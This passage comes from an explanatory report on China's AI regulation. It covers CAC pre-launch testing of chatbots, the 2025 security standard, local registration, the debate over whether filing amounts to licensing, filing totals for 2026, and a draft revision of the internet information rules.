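The company also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model before launch. If the officials object to an answer, for example about a political controversy, the company might block more keywords or train the model to answer differently. The officials then test it again, sometimes over several rounds, and the company cannot move on until they are satisfied. This can go on for a year, but one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail", because it can always adjust the model and try again.

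Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how the second procedure works. Some said that companies start it themselves, while others said that companies wait for the CAC to ask. Some said that provincial offices run the tests, while others said that these offices only forward documents to Beijing. A few said that the CAC had hired outside organizations to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify any. The sources agreed that control of content was the main concern and that the procedure kept changing, so companies that went through it a few months apart could have different experiences.

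The names were also confusing, because some lawyers had first called the procedure "security assessment 2.0" when companies already had other security assessments to complete. One lawyer summed up the CAC's approach as "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

Later evidence supports the main points. Pi and colleagues list the same documents and describe repeated consultation and testing with local offices, for which they found no explicit legal basis. Their sources don't include an official form or manual for this procedure, so they may have relied on accounts much like Bit Wise's. The attachments and repeated testing seem well established, but there is still very little evidence about which questions officials ask or how they mark the answers.

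### The 2025 safety standard

At first, companies and officials worked out informally whether a model was safe enough. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed numerical limits, which Sheehan summarizes. Less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive topics, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable.

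The draft also limited how many sensitive prompts a model could refuse to answer. Without such a limit, a company could pass easily by training its chatbot to decline every question about politics.

Those were draft figures. The current benchmark is a 2025 national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values". The 2023 measures also require chatbots to uphold those values. Pi and colleagues report that the standard covers the whole life of a service, from checking training data to monitoring outputs and managing risks after launch.

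Pi and colleagues call the standard a "de facto" benchmark for filing. Article 17 does not mention it, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The standard turns a vague duty to be safe into tasks a company can prepare for. The company can check samples of its training data, write keyword lists and test questions around the listed risks, and correct bad answers before officials see them.

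Testing also avoids part of the "black box" problem with recommendation algorithms, because officials can object to a chatbot's answer without understanding why the chatbot produced it. But a model that does well on prepared questions may do badly on unexpected ones, and a company that knows the categories in advance can train its model for the test.

### Local registration

Many companies offer AI features without training a model. A recipe app, for example, might send users' questions to an existing chatbot model and display the replies. Under a November 2026 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, applications that directly call a model already on file go through registration (登记, dengji) with the local internet office. Pi and colleagues describe this as a simpler process, mainly for record-keeping, in which officials do not review the substance beforehand.

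The app must still show users the model's name and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The notice covers apps that call a model "directly" and has no instructions for companies that retrain the model first.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A short-video feed | A public chatbot with its own model | An app that calls a filed model |
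| Main materials | Online form and self-assessment | Five attachments and test accounts | Simpler than for filing |
| Official review | Mostly whether the papers are complete | Repeated testing of the service | No substantive review beforehand |

Local registration probably relieved some of the pressure on the CAC. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and lower companies' costs. Local registration fits that promise, but it separates applications by whether their model is already on file rather than by risk, so a medical app and a recipe app could both qualify.

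### Filing or licensing

Two scholars quoted by Bit Wise described this system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch, which would mean the CAC mostly keeps records. Sheehan wrote that officials treated registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which would let the CAC decide which models the public can use.

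For generative AI service filing, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. Officials test a chatbot before launch and withhold acceptance until its answers improve, as a licensing authority would, even though the recommendation provisions, with their ten-day rule, do not describe a licence. Bit Wise concluded that officials can keep a product offline if its content controls or other safety measures do not satisfy them.

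Zhang's description fits local registration much better. Zhang may have heard about an early form of it, so both scholars could have been right about different companies. This is a guess, because the sentence Bit Wise quotes does not name the firms.

Ordinary algorithm filing is harder to classify. Officials mostly check the paperwork and do not judge how good or safe the algorithm is, which favours calling it a filing. Liu argues that the law should treat it as an administrative fact, meaning roughly that officials record information without granting permission. However, Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. Filing has therefore become a condition of launch for some apps, and companies that depend on these stores can't use the ten-day rule, although they could still open a website first.

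An earlier case shows that an app store can enforce China's AI rules very effectively, but not that it removed apps for lacking a filing number. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. Xie and Zhao quote its message to developers, which cited the deep synthesis rules but also referred to licences from the industry ministry, which are separate from a CAC filing.

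Pi and colleagues go further and describe the whole Chinese system as "pre-market approval". They write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal, with penalties ranging from takedowns and fines to criminal liability in extreme cases. The label fits generative AI service filing but is too broad for the rest of the system, given the ten-day rule. This is partly because Pi and colleagues use one term for both filing and local registration, although they acknowledge that registration involves no prior substantive approval.

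Officials have also acted against AI products already on the market. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree, includes the CAC's results from the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, in which officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is far more than the number of filed services, but the figure does not separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke other rules.

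Some local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen's maximum subsidy for each algorithm is ten times the largest fine in the recommendation provisions. Pi and colleagues trace that maximum to a 2024 notice from the city's Nanshan district. A company might file for the subsidy even if it doubted that the law required it to, so subsidies could increase the number of filings even if the number of algorithms in use stayed the same.

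### Generative AI totals in late 2026

Companies have continued to bring out AI services despite the demanding procedure. By 31 October 2026, they had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services, up from 190 in August 2024, and local registration for 955 applications or features. Officials accepted an average of about 40 filings a month between those dates, but a total of 133 in September and October 2026, when another 224 applications completed local registration.

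These totals too leave out unsuccessful attempts, so they cannot be used to judge how hard the procedure is. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the technology news outlet 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed filing. The rest are not necessarily failures, since research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

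Recent filings include models that run on phones. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a repost of the official notice. Three more followed in September and October. Apple's inclusion shows that foreign companies have to file too. A model on a phone can answer without sending the question to a company's server, which makes it harder for the company to catch bad answers after release and gives officials another reason to test the model beforehand.

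The September and October filings also include one "human-like interactive" service, a category for AI that imitates a personality and interacts emotionally with its users, as companion chatbots do. Special rules for these services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. The service appears to be the first of its kind on file since then, although the CAC does not call it the first or identify it in the announcement itself.

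None of these figures can be added to Pi and colleagues' count of 5,822 algorithm filings, because the same product can appear in both. A public chatbot usually goes through algorithm filing before generative AI service filing. ERNIE already has two algorithm filings, so adding its generative AI service filing would count one model three times. An app that calls ERNIE could also appear among the local registrations.

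### The single system and the draft revision

On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a single system that replaced two older ones, one for algorithms and one for blockchain services. People can use the search function that IT Home described to check whether a filing number shown in an app is genuine and belongs to the company displaying it.

The change seems to affect paperwork more than the rules. The CAC said it was standardizing filing and making it more convenient, and it did not drop any procedure or relax any test. Eleven days later, it was still telling generative AI providers to file or register through their local internet office. Companies now share an online system, but a chatbot provider must still prove far more than the owner of a video feed.

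The revision of the State Council's basic rules for internet information services, which date from 2000, may bring a larger legal change. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a new draft and invited comments until 2 August. Article 8 of the draft would require every internet information service, including the free services that now only have to file, to get approval from the telecommunications regulator.

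The draft does not appear to change the algorithm filing duty. Its first 32 articles do not require algorithms to be filed, and the business news outlet Yicai (2026) mentions no such requirement when summarising the draft's new AI section in *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*. According to Yicai, the section covers labelling AI-generated content, users' freedom to decline AI services, manipulation of public opinion, protection of platform workers and serious AI risks.

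The draft keeps the public-opinion test for security assessments, according to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. Services that meet the test would have to carry out an assessment under "relevant state regulations", much as they already must under Article 27 of the recommendation provisions. If the State Council adopted that wording, the assessment duty would have a firmer legal basis, because the council's regulations rank above the CAC's rules. Algorithm filing would still rest on the CAC's rules.
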